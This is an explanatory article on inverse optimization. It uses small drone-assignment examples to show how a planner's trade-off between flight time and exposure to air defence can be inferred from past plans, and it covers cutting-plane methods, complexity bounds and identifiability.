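# Learning a planner's objective weights from past choices by inverse optimization

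## Plans, objectives and weights

Inverse optimization methods infer a decision-maker's objective from past decisions. Ordinary optimization starts from an objective and a set of constraints and computes the best decision. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes the reverse process, which starts from decisions and computes an objective, constraints, or both, that would make those decisions optimal or nearly optimal. Researchers have used these methods to estimate what travellers care about when they choose routes and which goals clinicians pursue when they plan treatments.

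Another possible use is in software that assigns drones or other vehicles to tasks. The software needs weights that set how much an extra minute of flight counts relative to an extra minute within reach of an air-defence system. Inverse optimization would infer those weights from assignments people made earlier, or from changes people made to plans the software proposed.

### Finding the cheapest plan

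Planning software represents a mission largely as a set of yes-or-no decisions. *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (2026), a study of rescue drones, uses a grid of variables x<sub>ij</sub>, each equal to 1 if drone i goes to region j and 0 otherwise. Constraints rule out many assignments and routes. In that study, they limit the drones' speed, keep flight paths out of obstacles, preserve the radio link to a high-altitude platform and require a minimum reserve of flight time. A plan that meets every constraint is *feasible*.

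Usually many plans are feasible, so the software needs a way to rank them. It measures each plan on several *features*. A feature is a property of the plan that the objective counts, such as flight minutes or minutes of exposure to air defence. Every feature f has a *weight* w, the number that fixes how much one unit of it counts, and the weighted features add up to one cost for the whole plan x:

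cost(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

The *forward problem* is to find the feasible plan with the lowest cost, given the weights and constraints. The cost in the rescue study is a weighted sum of seven terms. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) has a cost for path length and a cost for threats. The threat cost is zero beyond a safety distance and grows as the drone gets closer.

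A very small mission is enough to show the mechanics. Two drones, A and B, must carry out two tasks, one drone to each task. Call this Mission 1. Each drone's flight time and exposure depend on which task it takes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 15 min flight, 12 min exposure | 25 min flight, 3 min exposure |
| Drone B | 35 min flight, 2 min exposure | 25 min flight, 8 min exposure |

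Only two plans are feasible. Plan P sends drone A to task 1 and drone B to task 2, for a total of 40 minutes of flight and 20 minutes of exposure. Plan Q swaps the drones, which raises flight time to 60 minutes and cuts exposure to 5. Neither plan is better on both features, so their ranking depends on the weights.

With two features there are two weights, but only their ratio matters. Doubling both would double the cost of every plan and leave the order unchanged. We can therefore set the weight on flight time to 1 and write

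cost = F + r × E

where F is total flight minutes, E is total exposure minutes and r is the *exchange rate*: the flight minutes a planner will spend to avoid one minute of exposure. If r is 1, plan P costs 40 + 20 = 60 and plan Q costs 60 + 5 = 65, so the software returns P. If r is 2, P costs 80 and Q costs 70, and the software returns Q. The drones, the tasks and the air defences are the same in both cases.

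The formula assumes that the same r applies to the first minute of exposure as to the twentieth, and that it does not matter which drone bears the risk. Objectives can take other forms. *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2025) minimises the total cost over all vehicles on a routine patrol, but after an accident it minimises the highest cost that any single vehicle incurs, so that information arrives as quickly as possible.

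A person can compare two plans by hand, but the number of candidates grows very fast. In *Coordinated Target Assignment and Intercept for Unmanned Air Vehicles*, Beard, McLain and colleagues (2002) allowed several drones to go to the same target, so six drones and ten targets gave 10⁶, or a million, possible assignments. They first discarded targets for which a drone's path was too long to justify the risk. Across 2,000 random trials, this left a median of 2,400 assignments to search. Software is good at this search, but it uses whatever weights it has, whether or not they are sensible.

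### Why the weights are hard to write down

Most studies of planning for several drones assume a predefined objective, according to the literature review in *MultiUAV-Plat* (2026). Beard and colleagues, however, reported how they chose the weights in theirs. Their software gave each segment of a flight path one penalty for length and another for threat, which fell with the fourth power of the distance to a radar. A single number between 0 and 1 divided the weight between the two penalties. Values near 1 produced the shortest paths, which did little to avoid radar, while values near 0 produced long detours. They chose 0.25 because they judged the resulting paths to be balanced, which is an informal kind of inverse optimization because they inferred the weight from the plans they preferred.

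The meaning of the 0.25 weight depends on the scale factor in the threat cost. A different scale factor would have required a different weight to get the same paths, so 0.25 can't be read simply as three parts threat to one part length. *OptArgus* (2026), a system that looks for errors in optimization models written by language models, lists this kind of confusion between scale and importance among typical mistakes. Modellers give similar weights to terms of vastly different size, or mix up a weight that expresses importance with one that only converts units. Suppose someone records exposure in Mission 1 in seconds and leaves r at 2. Plan P then costs 40 + 2 × 1,200 = 2,440 and plan Q costs 60 + 2 × 300 = 660, so flight time has almost no influence on the result.

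The difficulty extends beyond drones. The weighted sum is among the most common forms of objective in engineering, and *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) notes that its weights can be hard to interpret in practice. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) calls such weights "usually largely arbitrary values, specified in an ad-hoc fashion".

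Trial and error helps up to a point. *Purchase and Production Optimization in a Meat Processing Plant* (2025) tried several sets of weights on five objectives. Equal weights gave a good compromise, as did sets that counted the two most important objectives ten or a hundred times as heavily as the rest. The company kept several predefined sets and chooses among them according to its buying strategy and the state of its stock. *MOAR Planner* (2026), which plans inspection flights, adjusts its cost coefficients during the flight as risk factors change. Neither case had a single correct set of weights, because the right trade-off depended on the situation.

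Why can't an experienced planner simply state the numbers? Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, who studied planners at the chemical company Dow, give several reasons, and most of them carry over to drones:

- Some costs are hidden. A factory planner worries about wear on equipment that no model prices, and a drone planner may do the same about airframes.
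- Uncertainty affects the decision without appearing in the model. In a factory it is mostly future demand. Over hostile ground it could be a radar that nobody has located yet.
- Nobody has stated how competing goals rank against each other.
- A local decision has effects elsewhere. A plant belongs to a supply chain, and a drone that spends its endurance on one task is unavailable to the unit next door.

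Sometimes the explanation is duller, and the information is missing because nobody documented it.

Listing the features is easier than weighting them. Dixit and colleagues found in an interview that a planner could name the considerations without much trouble, but it remained unclear how strongly planners prioritise one over another. Planners and modellers usually work this out through a long series of discussions, with repeated adjustments until the output looks right.

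Past plans seem to offer a way around this. A planner who cannot put a number on a minute of exposure has still traded exposure against flight time in every assignment, and the assignments are often on file. Dixit and colleagues reason that the right objective is often implicit in the decisions of an expert with years of practice, which is a fairly strong assumption. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, point out that expert decisions also reflect unwritten organisational policies and rules of thumb. Old plans therefore mix these influences with the planner's objective.

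### Planner and commander

So far "the planner" has meant anyone whose preferences matter, but there are two roles. The *planner* makes or edits the assignment of vehicles to tasks, and the *commander* is the person whose purposes the plan should serve. One person may hold both roles in a small unit, but in a larger headquarters they are different people, and several people can handle the weights in turn.

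The 2016 revision of the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) described one such procedure. The chief of staff weights each criterion by its estimated importance, and the commander adjusts or approves the weights. The staff ranks the candidate plans on each criterion, with 1 for the best, multiplies the ranks by the weights and adds them up. The plan with the lowest total is preferred, but the commander can choose another. In the manual's sample, two plans score 11 and 10 on five criteria, so the second is preferred. If the weight on one criterion, mass, is raised from 2 to 4, the totals become 13 and 14, and the first plan is preferred instead.

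The Army acknowledged this fragility, calling the weighting potentially "highly subjective" and telling staffs that their judgments of relative weight often change during close analysis. The same revision also corrected errors in the Army's instructions for weighting criteria, and a 2016 article in *Army Chemical Review* described improper weighting as a common mistake. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced that chapter, so these details may be out of date.

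Planners still have discretion over weights, at least in one retired officer's advice. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025) tells planners always to weight risks to the mission above risks to the force, but how far above is "completely at the planner's discretion". In Mission 1, a drone arriving too late is a risk to the mission, and losing one to air defence is a risk to the force. Two planners who both follow Brender's rule could therefore use quite different values of r while serving the same commander.

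The estimated weights therefore depend on whose decisions the file contains. If it holds the staff's proposals, inverse optimization will estimate the staff's weights. If it holds only the plans that the commander selected, the estimate will lean towards the commander's weights, though the staff decided which plans the commander saw. A commander who approves a proposal without changing it may agree with the trade-off, or may have been too busy to revise it.

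### Learning the objective or copying the behaviour

A more direct way to use past plans is to imitate them. *Behaviour cloning* trains a model to map a situation straight to the action the expert took, without using an objective. For Mission 1, the training example would be roughly "with drones and air defences placed like this, send A to task 2 and B to task 1". With enough examples, the model can reproduce the planner's assignments in similar situations.

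A cloned model can fail when the situation changes, for example when a third drone becomes available or an air-defence battery moves and makes task 2 the dangerous one. The model has learned which drone went where, but it does not represent the reasons for those assignments. Holani and colleagues note that behaviour cloning tends to overfit because its predictions need not be consistent with the expert's underlying objectives. The model may also propose an assignment that breaks a constraint, unless the designers add a separate check.

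Inverse optimization takes the constraints and the list of features as known and estimates only the weights, so it learns less from the same data, but what it learns is easier to reuse. The software solves the forward problem again for each new mission, including any new drone or threat, and searches only among feasible plans. A person can also inspect the result. An estimate of r = 2 means that two minutes of flight are worth one minute of exposure, and a commander can object to that much more easily than to several thousand parameters in a neural network.

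The drawback is that inverse optimization depends on an accurate model of which plans were available. If drone B could not have flown to task 2 that day, then plan P was never available, and the choice of Q carries no information about r. A cloned model would not need this information to repeat the choice. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a close relative, infers a reward function from sequences of states and actions, whereas inverse optimization works from solutions to a constrained optimization problem.

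### Two missions, two choices

In Mission 1, the planner chose Q, so the drones flew for 60 minutes with 5 minutes of exposure. Another available plan had 40 minutes of flight and 20 minutes of exposure.

The same planner later faced Mission 2, which also had two feasible plans. Plan R takes 50 flight minutes with 12 minutes of exposure, and Plan S takes 80 flight minutes with 2 minutes of exposure. This time the planner chose R, the plan with more exposure.

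| | Flight minutes (F) | Exposure minutes (E) | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, plan P | 40 | 20 | |
| Mission 1, plan Q | 60 | 5 | chosen |
| Mission 2, plan R | 50 | 12 | chosen |
| Mission 2, plan S | 80 | 2 | |

The planner could have used the same exchange rate r in both missions, even though it chose the safer plan in Mission 1 and the riskier one in Mission 2. The missions differed in how much the planner had to give up for added safety. Is there a value of r that makes Q optimal in Mission 1 and R optimal in Mission 2, and if so, how closely do the two choices constrain it?

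## How inverse optimization recovers weights from plans

A single exchange rate can explain both choices if it lies between 4/3 and 3. At r = 2, for example, plan Q has a lower objective value than plan P, and plan R has a value of 74, compared with 84 for plan S. The derivation of these limits assumes that the planner makes no mistakes, so every recorded plan had the lowest objective value of any feasible plan under the planner's own weights. Real planners are less consistent, but the methods for inconsistent planners build on this case.

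### Comparing each choice with its alternatives

If the chosen plan was the cheapest one available, no alternative cost less. Write w for the list of weights and f for the list of a plan's feature values. The condition is then

w·f(chosen) ≤ w·f(alternative), for every feasible alternative,

where w·f is the plan's cost, the weighted sum of its features. The feature values are on record, so the weights are the only unknowns.

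In Mission 1 the planner chose Q over P, which gives 60 + 5r ≤ 40 + 20r, or r ≥ 4/3. The planner accepted 20 extra minutes of flight to avoid 15 minutes of exposure, so avoiding a minute of exposure must have been worth at least 4/3 minutes of flight. In Mission 2 the planner chose R over S, which gives 50 + 12r ≤ 80 + 2r, or r ≤ 3. The planner did not accept 30 extra minutes of flight to avoid 10 minutes of exposure.

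More missions would add limits of the same kind. With two features, each trade-off rate that the planner accepted is a lower limit on r, and each rate that the planner declined is an upper limit. The *consistent set*, meaning all weights under which every observed plan is optimal, runs from the highest rate accepted to the lowest rate declined. Some comparisons carry no information. A third plan in Mission 1 with 70 minutes of flight and 9 of exposure would have been worse than Q on both features, so choosing Q over it would fit any positive weights.

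The consistent set can be drawn on a graph with the weight on flight time on one axis and the weight on exposure on the other. Each comparison gives a straight line through the origin and rules out the weights on one side of it. Missions 1 and 2 leave a wedge between the lines r = 4/3 and r = 3. With more features, the wedge becomes a *convex cone*, a set that contains every positive multiple of any list of weights in it and the sum of any two such lists. Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, describe the same cone as the set of weights under which no direction from the chosen plan to an alternative lowers the cost.

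At the tip of the cone, all the weights are zero. Every plan then has an objective value of zero and is optimal, so these weights satisfy every comparison but explain none of the planner's choices. Setting the weight on flight time to 1 excludes this case but assumes that the planner cares about flight time. Chan, Lee and Terekhov, in *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of Fit*, instead make the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. On that scale, Missions 1 and 2 put the weight on exposure between 4/7 and 3/4.

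A third feature makes each comparison harder to interpret. Suppose the objective also counts minutes when nobody is watching the target area, with weight s, and that Q leaves a gap of 4 minutes while P leaves none. Choosing Q now implies 60 + 5r + 4s ≤ 40 + 20r, or 15r − 4s ≥ 20. This constrains r and s jointly, so the planner may have a low r and care little about gaps, or a high r and care more about them.

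In principle, one can recover the consistent set by listing every alternative and writing down its inequality. Chan and colleagues report that early work relied on this definition and concentrated on integer and network problems, where the list can be finite. But even a finite list can be very long. With the million assignments in Beard and colleagues' study, one observed plan would give 999,999 inequalities, and fifty such missions would give about 50 million.

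### Using prices to prove that an assignment is optimal

For some problems a much shorter list is enough. Take the standard assignment problem, with n drones, n tasks and one drone for each task. Let c<sub>ij</sub> be the cost of sending drone i to task j. Suppose someone can find a number u<sub>i</sub> for every drone and a number v<sub>j</sub> for every task such that

c<sub>ij</sub> − u<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>j</sub> ≥ 0 for every pair, with equality for the pairs in the chosen plan.

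The chosen plan must then be optimal. Its total cost equals the sum of all the u's and v's, because each drone and task appears in it exactly once. Any other assignment also uses each drone and task once, and each of its pairs costs at least u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub>, so its total can't be lower. By linear programming theory, the converse also holds, so such numbers exist for every optimal assignment. They are called *dual variables*, and people often read them as prices.

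In inverse optimization the costs depend on the unknown weights. For Mission 1, c<sub>ij</sub> is flight time plus r times exposure, which gives 15 + 12r for drone A on task 1, 25 + 3r for A on task 2, 35 + 2r for B on task 1 and 25 + 8r for B on task 2. Plan Q uses A on task 2 and B on task 1, so the conditions are:

- u<sub>A</sub> + v₂ = 25 + 3r
- u<sub>B</sub> + v₁ = 35 + 2r
- u<sub>A</sub> + v₁ ≤ 15 + 12r
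- u<sub>B</sub> + v₂ ≤ 25 + 8r

Adding the two equalities shows that the four prices sum to 60 + 5r. Adding the two inequalities shows that they sum to at most 40 + 20r. Both can hold only if r ≥ 4/3, the same limit as before. At r = 2, the prices u<sub>A</sub> = 0, u<sub>B</sub> = 4, v₁ = 35 and v₂ = 31 meet all four conditions. At r = 1, no prices meet them, because their sum would have to be 65 and also at most 60.

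With two drones, this takes more work than comparing two plans, but with many drones it takes far less. Ten drones and ten tasks allow 3,628,800 assignments but need only 100 conditions on the prices. These conditions are linear in the prices and in r, so a standard linear programming solver can search for the prices and r together.

The same approach works for any *linear program*, a problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and variables that can take fractional values. Ahuja and Orlin (2001) used it in *Inverse Optimization* to show that the inverse of a linear program can also be a linear program. Each constraint of the forward problem gets a number called a multiplier, which can be above zero only if the observed plan meets that constraint exactly.

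### Staying close to prior weights

The conditions so far determine which weights are possible, but software needs a single set to run. Ahuja and Orlin start with an existing estimate of the costs, c, and look for the costs d closest to c that make the observed plan optimal. They measure the distance between c and d as either the sum of the individual changes or the largest of them. Both versions keep the problem linear.

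If the staff had guessed an exchange rate of r = 2 before looking at Missions 1 and 2, the rule would leave the guess unchanged, because that rate is already consistent with both choices. It would raise a guess of 1 to 4/3 and lower a guess of 5 to 3. The result therefore depends on the guess as well as on the plans. A guess that has to change moves only to the edge of the consistent set, where the observed plan only ties with an alternative.

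Ahuja and Orlin's own version for assignments adjusts the cost of each drone-task pair separately. With a prior r of 1, the four pairs in Mission 1 cost 27, 28, 37 and 33, and the cheapest plan is P, at 60 against 65 for Q. Their method solves this ordinary assignment problem to get a price u<sub>i</sub> for each drone and v<sub>j</sub> for each task. It then lowers the cost of each pair that is in the observed plan but not in the cheapest one by c<sub>ij</sub> − u<sub>i</sub> − v<sub>j</sub>. One valid set of prices leaves the cost of A on task 2 unchanged and cuts the cost of B on task 1 from 37 to 32, so Q also costs 60.

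That correction takes little computation, but it is of little use for Mission 2, where the tasks are different. Lowering the cost of sending drone B to task 1 by 5 means nothing there, whereas an exchange rate still applies. The pair-by-pair version suits problems in which someone can change individual costs. One of Ahuja and Orlin's examples is a transport authority looking for the smallest tolls that would get drivers to take its preferred routes. Learning a planner's objective requires keeping each pair's cost tied to its features and adjusting only the weights.

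Bulut and Ralphs point out that the minimal-change rule also depends on how the weights are scaled. Doubling every weight changes the distance from the prior, although the preferences stay the same. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore fix the scale first.

### Why routes and other whole-number plans need another method

A drone can't be split between two tasks, but the plain assignment problem always has a best solution that splits none, even when the solver is allowed to use fractions. This is why dual prices work for that problem. Extra constraints, such as a limit on total exposure or the rules that link tasks into a route, usually remove this guarantee.

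For example, suppose a standing order in Mission 1 had capped total exposure at 10 minutes. That would have ruled out plan P, so the choice of Q would have given no information about r. But a linear program that allows fractions would still permit a blend of one third of P and two thirds of Q, which has exactly 10 minutes of exposure. At r = 0 the blend's objective value is 53.3, lower than Q's 60. To make Q optimal against the blend, the price conditions would again require r ≥ 4/3, so a forced choice would wrongly count as evidence that the planner was cautious.

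Chan and colleagues explain that inverse optimization is generally difficult for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers, because a small number of equations can't prove that a solution is optimal. Duality theory does exist for these programs, but it replaces each list of prices with a function. According to their survey, Schaefer used this theory in 2009 to write the inverse problem exactly, but his formulation needs an exponential number of variables and constraints. Turner and Chan later replaced the function with linear and quadratic approximations, which often found the optimal answer on small problems.

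### The cutting-plane algorithm

The usual way out goes back to the original inequalities and generates only the ones that matter. Chan and colleagues credit the method to Wang, who proposed it in 2009. It relies on the planning software that already solves the forward problem:

1. Start with a guess at the weights and an empty list of comparisons.
2. Solve the forward problem for each observed mission under the current weights.
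3. Wherever the software finds a plan that is strictly cheaper than the planner's, add the inequality that makes the planner's plan at least as cheap as that one.
4. Find the weights closest to the original guess that satisfy every inequality on the list.
5. Repeat from step 2, and stop when the software finds no cheaper plan in any mission.

Each added inequality is a *cut*, because it removes the weights that just failed. Step 4 is a small linear program. Step 2 needs only one forward solution per mission to check the planner's choice against every alternative, because if the plan with the lowest objective value is no lower than the planner's, no other plan is either. If there are finitely many plans, the process must end, because each unsuccessful round finds a plan that isn't yet on the list. A plan already on the list can't violate its inequality again, since the weights from step 4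 satisfy every inequality there.

Here is the run for Missions 1 and 2, starting from r = 0, a planner who ignores exposure:

| Round | r | Cost of P and Q | Cost of R and S | Inequality added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 and 60 | 50 and 80 | r ≥ 4/3 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 66.7 and 66.7 | 66 and 82.7 | none |

In round 1, the software returns P for Mission 1 and the planner's own choice, R, for Mission 2. P has a lower objective value than the planner's choice for Mission 1. The value closest to 0 that satisfies r ≥ 4/3 is 4/3. In round 2, Q ties with P and R beats S, so both of the planner's choices are optimal and the algorithm stops.

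The answer is correct, but so is every other value of r from 4/3 to 3. The algorithm never generated the inequality r ≤ 3 because it never tried a value of r above 3. If it had started from r = 5, the software would have returned S for Mission 2, added r ≤ 3 and stopped at 3. The estimate of 4/3 for the planner's exchange rate therefore depends partly on the starting guess.

The tie is also a practical problem, because at r = 4/3 the planning software may return either P or Q for Mission 1 and so may fail to reproduce the plan it learned from. Bulut and Ralphs's small example ends in a tie too. They maximise a value instead of minimising a cost, start from weights of 2 and −1, and want the point (0, 3) to be optimal. The first cut changes the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, and the second changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, where (0, 3) and the rival point (3, 1) both score 1.8.

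Holani and colleagues use a version that fits one set of weights to many observed plans, solving one forward problem per plan in each round. It also allows a planner's choice to violate its inequality by some amount but keeps the total violation small, which matters when planners are inconsistent.

### How much computation it takes

Most of the difficulty comes from the forward problem. Bulut and Ralphs made this precise by comparing two yes-or-no questions. The forward question is whether a plan exists that is at least as good as some target. A yes is easy to prove by presenting such a plan, which anyone can check. The inverse question is whether any weights within a given distance of the prior make the observed plan optimal. A no has a short proof, consisting of a few alternative plans whose inequalities rule out all the weights in that range. Proving a yes requires showing that, for some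 weights in the range, no plan is better than the observed one. The forward question is NP-complete and the inverse question is coNP-complete, so each is among the hardest in its class.

A headquarters whose software can't solve the forward problem to optimality therefore can't confirm the learned weights either. The software can still make progress, because any plan with a lower objective value than the planner's gives a valid cut, even if it isn't optimal. Only the final check needs a proven optimum.

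Dixit and colleagues took advantage of this at Dow. They trained on 50 historical production plans, each covering eight products over 200 time periods, and allowed at most 20 rounds, or up to 1,000 forward solutions per training run. They gave the solver little time per problem in the early rounds and more in later ones. The work ran on 24 processor cores. That is modest computing power for a calculation that a staff would make occasionally, though a drone mission with many routing decisions could have a harder forward problem than a factory.

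Chan and colleagues describe two methods that make each round more efficient. Duan and Wang compute several cuts in parallel. Bodur and colleagues search for plans with a lower objective value only in the neighbourhood of the observed plan, which makes each search smaller and often gives better cuts. For drones, neighbouring plans might be those in which two vehicles swap tasks.

Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, shows that the cutting-plane rule reaches an exact answer after finitely many rounds. The most detailed recent bounds on the number of rounds are for a different method, *projected subgradient descent*, which also solves the forward problem in every round but keeps no list of cuts. It adjusts the weights slightly based on the difference between the software's plans and the planner's. In Mission 1 at r = 0, the software's plan has 15 more minutes of exposure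 than the planner's and 20 fewer minutes of flight, so the method raises the weight on exposure and lowers the weight on flight time. It then returns the weights to a fixed scale, such as a sum of 1.

Kitaoka had already shown in *Exact Solution to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization of MILPs in Finite Time* (2024) that this method can match all the observed plans exactly after a finite number of updates. That number grows roughly as 1/γ², where the margin γ measures how clearly the best possible weights separate the planner's choices from the alternatives. In Missions 1 and 2 the separation is widest at r = 2, which gives weights of 1/3 on flight time and 2/3 on exposure. With these weights, Q beats P and R beats S, each by 10/3. Changing only one of the two plans would worsen the average objective over the two missions by 5/3, which is the value of γ.

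Nobody knows the margin before solving the problem, so the 2024 result could not say how long a run would take. Kitaoka (2026), in *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs*, filled this gap with guaranteed minimum values for γ. They depend on the number of observed plans N, the number of weights d and the structure of the problem:

- For integer programs in general, with features that take whole-number values, the guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially as d grows.
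- For *totally unimodular* constraints, a class that includes those of the plain assignment problem, the number of updates is at most of order N² d<sup>d+1</sup> 4<sup>d−1</sup>, times some polynomial factors.
- For *M-convex* sets, where planners can move between options by simple exchanges, as when they choose which 5 of 20 sites to watch, the order is N² d⁴, again times polynomial factors.

The bounds for the last two classes assume that every decision variable has its own weight. For ten drones and ten tasks, d would be 100, and the totally unimodular bound would exceed 10²⁶⁰ updates, too large to be a useful forecast. A planner with a handful of features has a much smaller d and falls under the general bound, which can also be very loose. For Missions 1 and 2, it guarantees a margin of only about 1/190, when the true margin is 5/3. Because the number of updates grows as 1/γ², the guaranteed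 margin allows about 100,000 times as many updates as the true one.

However, the exponential growth does occur in the worst case. Kitaoka constructed a family of integer programs whose margins shrink exponentially with d. This is a reason to keep the list of features short, even if someone could interpret fifty weights.

All these bounds assume that the planner's choices were exactly optimal. A more encouraging result about data also relies on this assumption. In *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, Kitaoka cites 2026 work by Fatemi and colleagues on planners who always choose the only optimal plan under their true weights. Fatemi and colleagues bounded the probability that the planner's choice in a new mission would not be optimal under the learned weights. The bound is proportional to d/N, where d is the number of features and N is the number of observed plans.

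## Why many weights, or none, explain the same plans

Every exchange rate from 4/3 to 3 explains the planner's choices in Missions 1 and 2, but these rates can disagree about the next mission. Suppose Mission 3 has two feasible plans:

| | Flight minutes (F) | Exposure minutes (E) | Cost at r = 1.5 | Cost at r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan U | 30 | 25 | 67.5 | 92.5 |
| Plan V | 50 | 15 | 72.5 | 87.5 |

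Plan U scores better when r is below 2, and plan V scores better when r is above 2. The planner's record is compatible with either ranking, so the software's choice depends on how someone picked r from the range. A commander who sees the software return V might assume that past plans favor V over U, although they support both equally well.

In other missions, every rate in the same range gives the same plan. If one plan takes 40 minutes of flight with 10 of exposure and another takes 45 with 2, the second has the lower objective value at any rate above 5/8, so it is the better plan at every rate from 4/3 to 3. To check a new mission, we only need to compare objective values at the two ends of the range, because a plan that beats every alternative at both ends also beats them at every rate in between.

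Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, also judge the weights by their effect on the next decision. They study when an organisation should revise a plan made under older conditions, such as a set of police districts that balances response time against officers' workload. The districts are on record without the weights the planner gave the two goals. Their test requires knowing the weights only precisely enough to tell whether the old plan is still adequate. For instance, if demand grows evenly across the city, the old districts can remain optimal.

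Weights are *identifiable* if enough data of the kind at hand could narrow them to one answer, up to scale, and unidentifiable if no amount could. A wide range after two missions doesn't show that the weights are unidentifiable, since further missions may narrow it.

### Where the data leave the weights open

The mildest failure is that the data determine only the ratios between weights. A convention such as setting one weight to 1 fixes their scale and also excludes the all-zero weights.

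A more serious difficulty is that plans change in jumps while weights change smoothly. As r rises from 4/3, plan Q remains the best plan in Mission 1, so the planner's behaviour doesn't change. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, give the general argument for a finite list of plans. If the planner's choice is strictly better than every alternative under the true weights, it stays strictly better after a small enough change to those weights. The record of choices therefore can't rule out weights that are close enough to the true ones.

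Repeating the mission doesn't narrow the range of weights that explain the planner's choice. If the planner faces Mission 1 a hundred times and chooses Q each time, every choice gives the same inequality, r ≥ 4/3. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) states this precisely for linear programs. It considers someone who faces the same problem repeatedly, such as an operator who dispatches the same fleet over the same network every day. The feasible decisions form a bounded shape with flat sides and corners, and the true costs come from a continuous probability distribution. With probability one, a single decision is then optimal, and it lies at a corner. The costs that make this corner optimal form a cone with as many dimensions as there are costs, so every cost can vary somewhat. The cone depends only on the corner, so observing the same decision again doesn't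 shrink it.

Inferring weights from a plan is like inferring the tilt of a box from the corner where a ball has come to rest. The corner shows roughly which way the box tilts, but a slightly different tilt would have left the ball in the same place. Watching the ball for longer gives no further information about the angle.

Repetition helps when the records are noisy. Ahmadi and colleagues fit one decision to all K records, and under a squared-error measure the expected distance between their estimate and the true decision is at most 2σ/√K, where σ² is the expected squared size of the noise. They then report the whole cone of costs that fit the estimated decision. Knowing the signs of the costs can occasionally narrow the cone to a single answer, as in one of their two-variable examples. Accepting costs that make the decision only nearly optimal can't narrow it, because that adds candidates.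 A thousand patrols over the same ground may therefore provide less information about r than two missions with different trade-offs.

Sometimes a method returns a single answer that the data don't justify. Gupta and Zhang (2020), in *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, show how this happens when records of a linear program's decisions are noisy. A common method moves each record to a nearby point that could be optimal, often in the middle of a flat side of the feasible region. Only one direction of costs makes such a point optimal, so the method appears to have identified the costs exactly. Gupta and Zhang allow only corners as fitted decisions, which restores the full range of costs that could explain each one.

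Features that always move together cause a different kind of failure. Suppose every drone uses 2% of its battery per minute of flight, and the objective has a weight w<sub>F</sub> on flight minutes and a weight w<sub>B</sub> on battery percentage. The two terms add up to

w<sub>F</sub>F + w<sub>B</sub> × 2F = (w<sub>F</sub> + 2w<sub>B</sub>)F.

Past plans can show how the sum w<sub>F</sub> + 2w<sub>B</sub> compares with the weight on exposure, but not how that sum divides between w<sub>F</sub> and w<sub>B</sub>. For the drone used in those plans, w<sub>F</sub> = 1 and w<sub>B</sub> = 0 rank every plan in the same order as w<sub>F</sub> = 0 and w<sub>B</sub> = 0.5. The division starts to matter when a new drone uses only 1% of its battery per minute. Each minute of flight then adds the same penalty as before under the first pair of weights, but half as much under the second.

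In *Inverse multiobjective optimization*, Gebken and Peitz (2019) rule out such exact overlaps in advance. They build objectives from simple functions whose derivatives must be linearly independent, meaning that no derivative is a combination of the others. They also arrange the optimality conditions in a matrix whose singular values show how many independent objectives fit the data. When several fit, they see no obvious choice but suggest the one with the fewest terms because it is easier to interpret.

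We can do a similar check for vehicle plans by listing the difference in features between each chosen plan and each of its alternatives, then looking for a change in the weights that leaves the cost of every difference unchanged. In the battery example, adding 2 to w<sub>F</sub> and subtracting 1 from w<sub>B</sub> is such a change. These changes can be hard to spot by eye when there are many features. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) gives an example from automatic control, where some costs apply to the system's state and others to the control inputs. If the linear costs of both kinds are unknown, no parameter is identifiable and the data determine only certain combinations of parameters. If the linear costs of only one kind are unknown, they may be identifiable.

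The last failure occurs when a feature is the same in every option. Suppose the staff care about minutes flown over a village, but every drone in the archive took off from the same airstrip and every feasible plan spent 6 minutes over the village. If s is the weight on those minutes, the cost of every plan includes the term 6s, which cancels out of every comparison, so any value of s fits. A standing order against flying over the village can have the same effect, because every feasible plan then spends zero minutes there. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) therefore requires features that vary with the decision. Planning software can go wrong when the unit moves to another airstrip or somebody lifts the ban, because no past plan influenced its value for s, which may be zero.

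### Plans that no weights explain

A planner can also make a sensible choice that fits no weights at all. Suppose drone A in Mission 1 could take a longer route to task 1, with 27 minutes of flight and 6 of exposure. Sending B to task 2 as before gives a third plan, T:

| | Flight minutes (F) | Exposure minutes (E) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 40 | 20 |
| Plan Q | 60 | 5 |
| Plan T | 52 | 14 |

No other plan is at least as good as T on both features, so T is not dominated. But T's weighted total, 52 + 14r, is no more than P's, 40 + 20r, only if r ≥ 2. It is no more than Q's, 60 + 5r, only if r ≤ 8/9, so no value of r satisfies both conditions.

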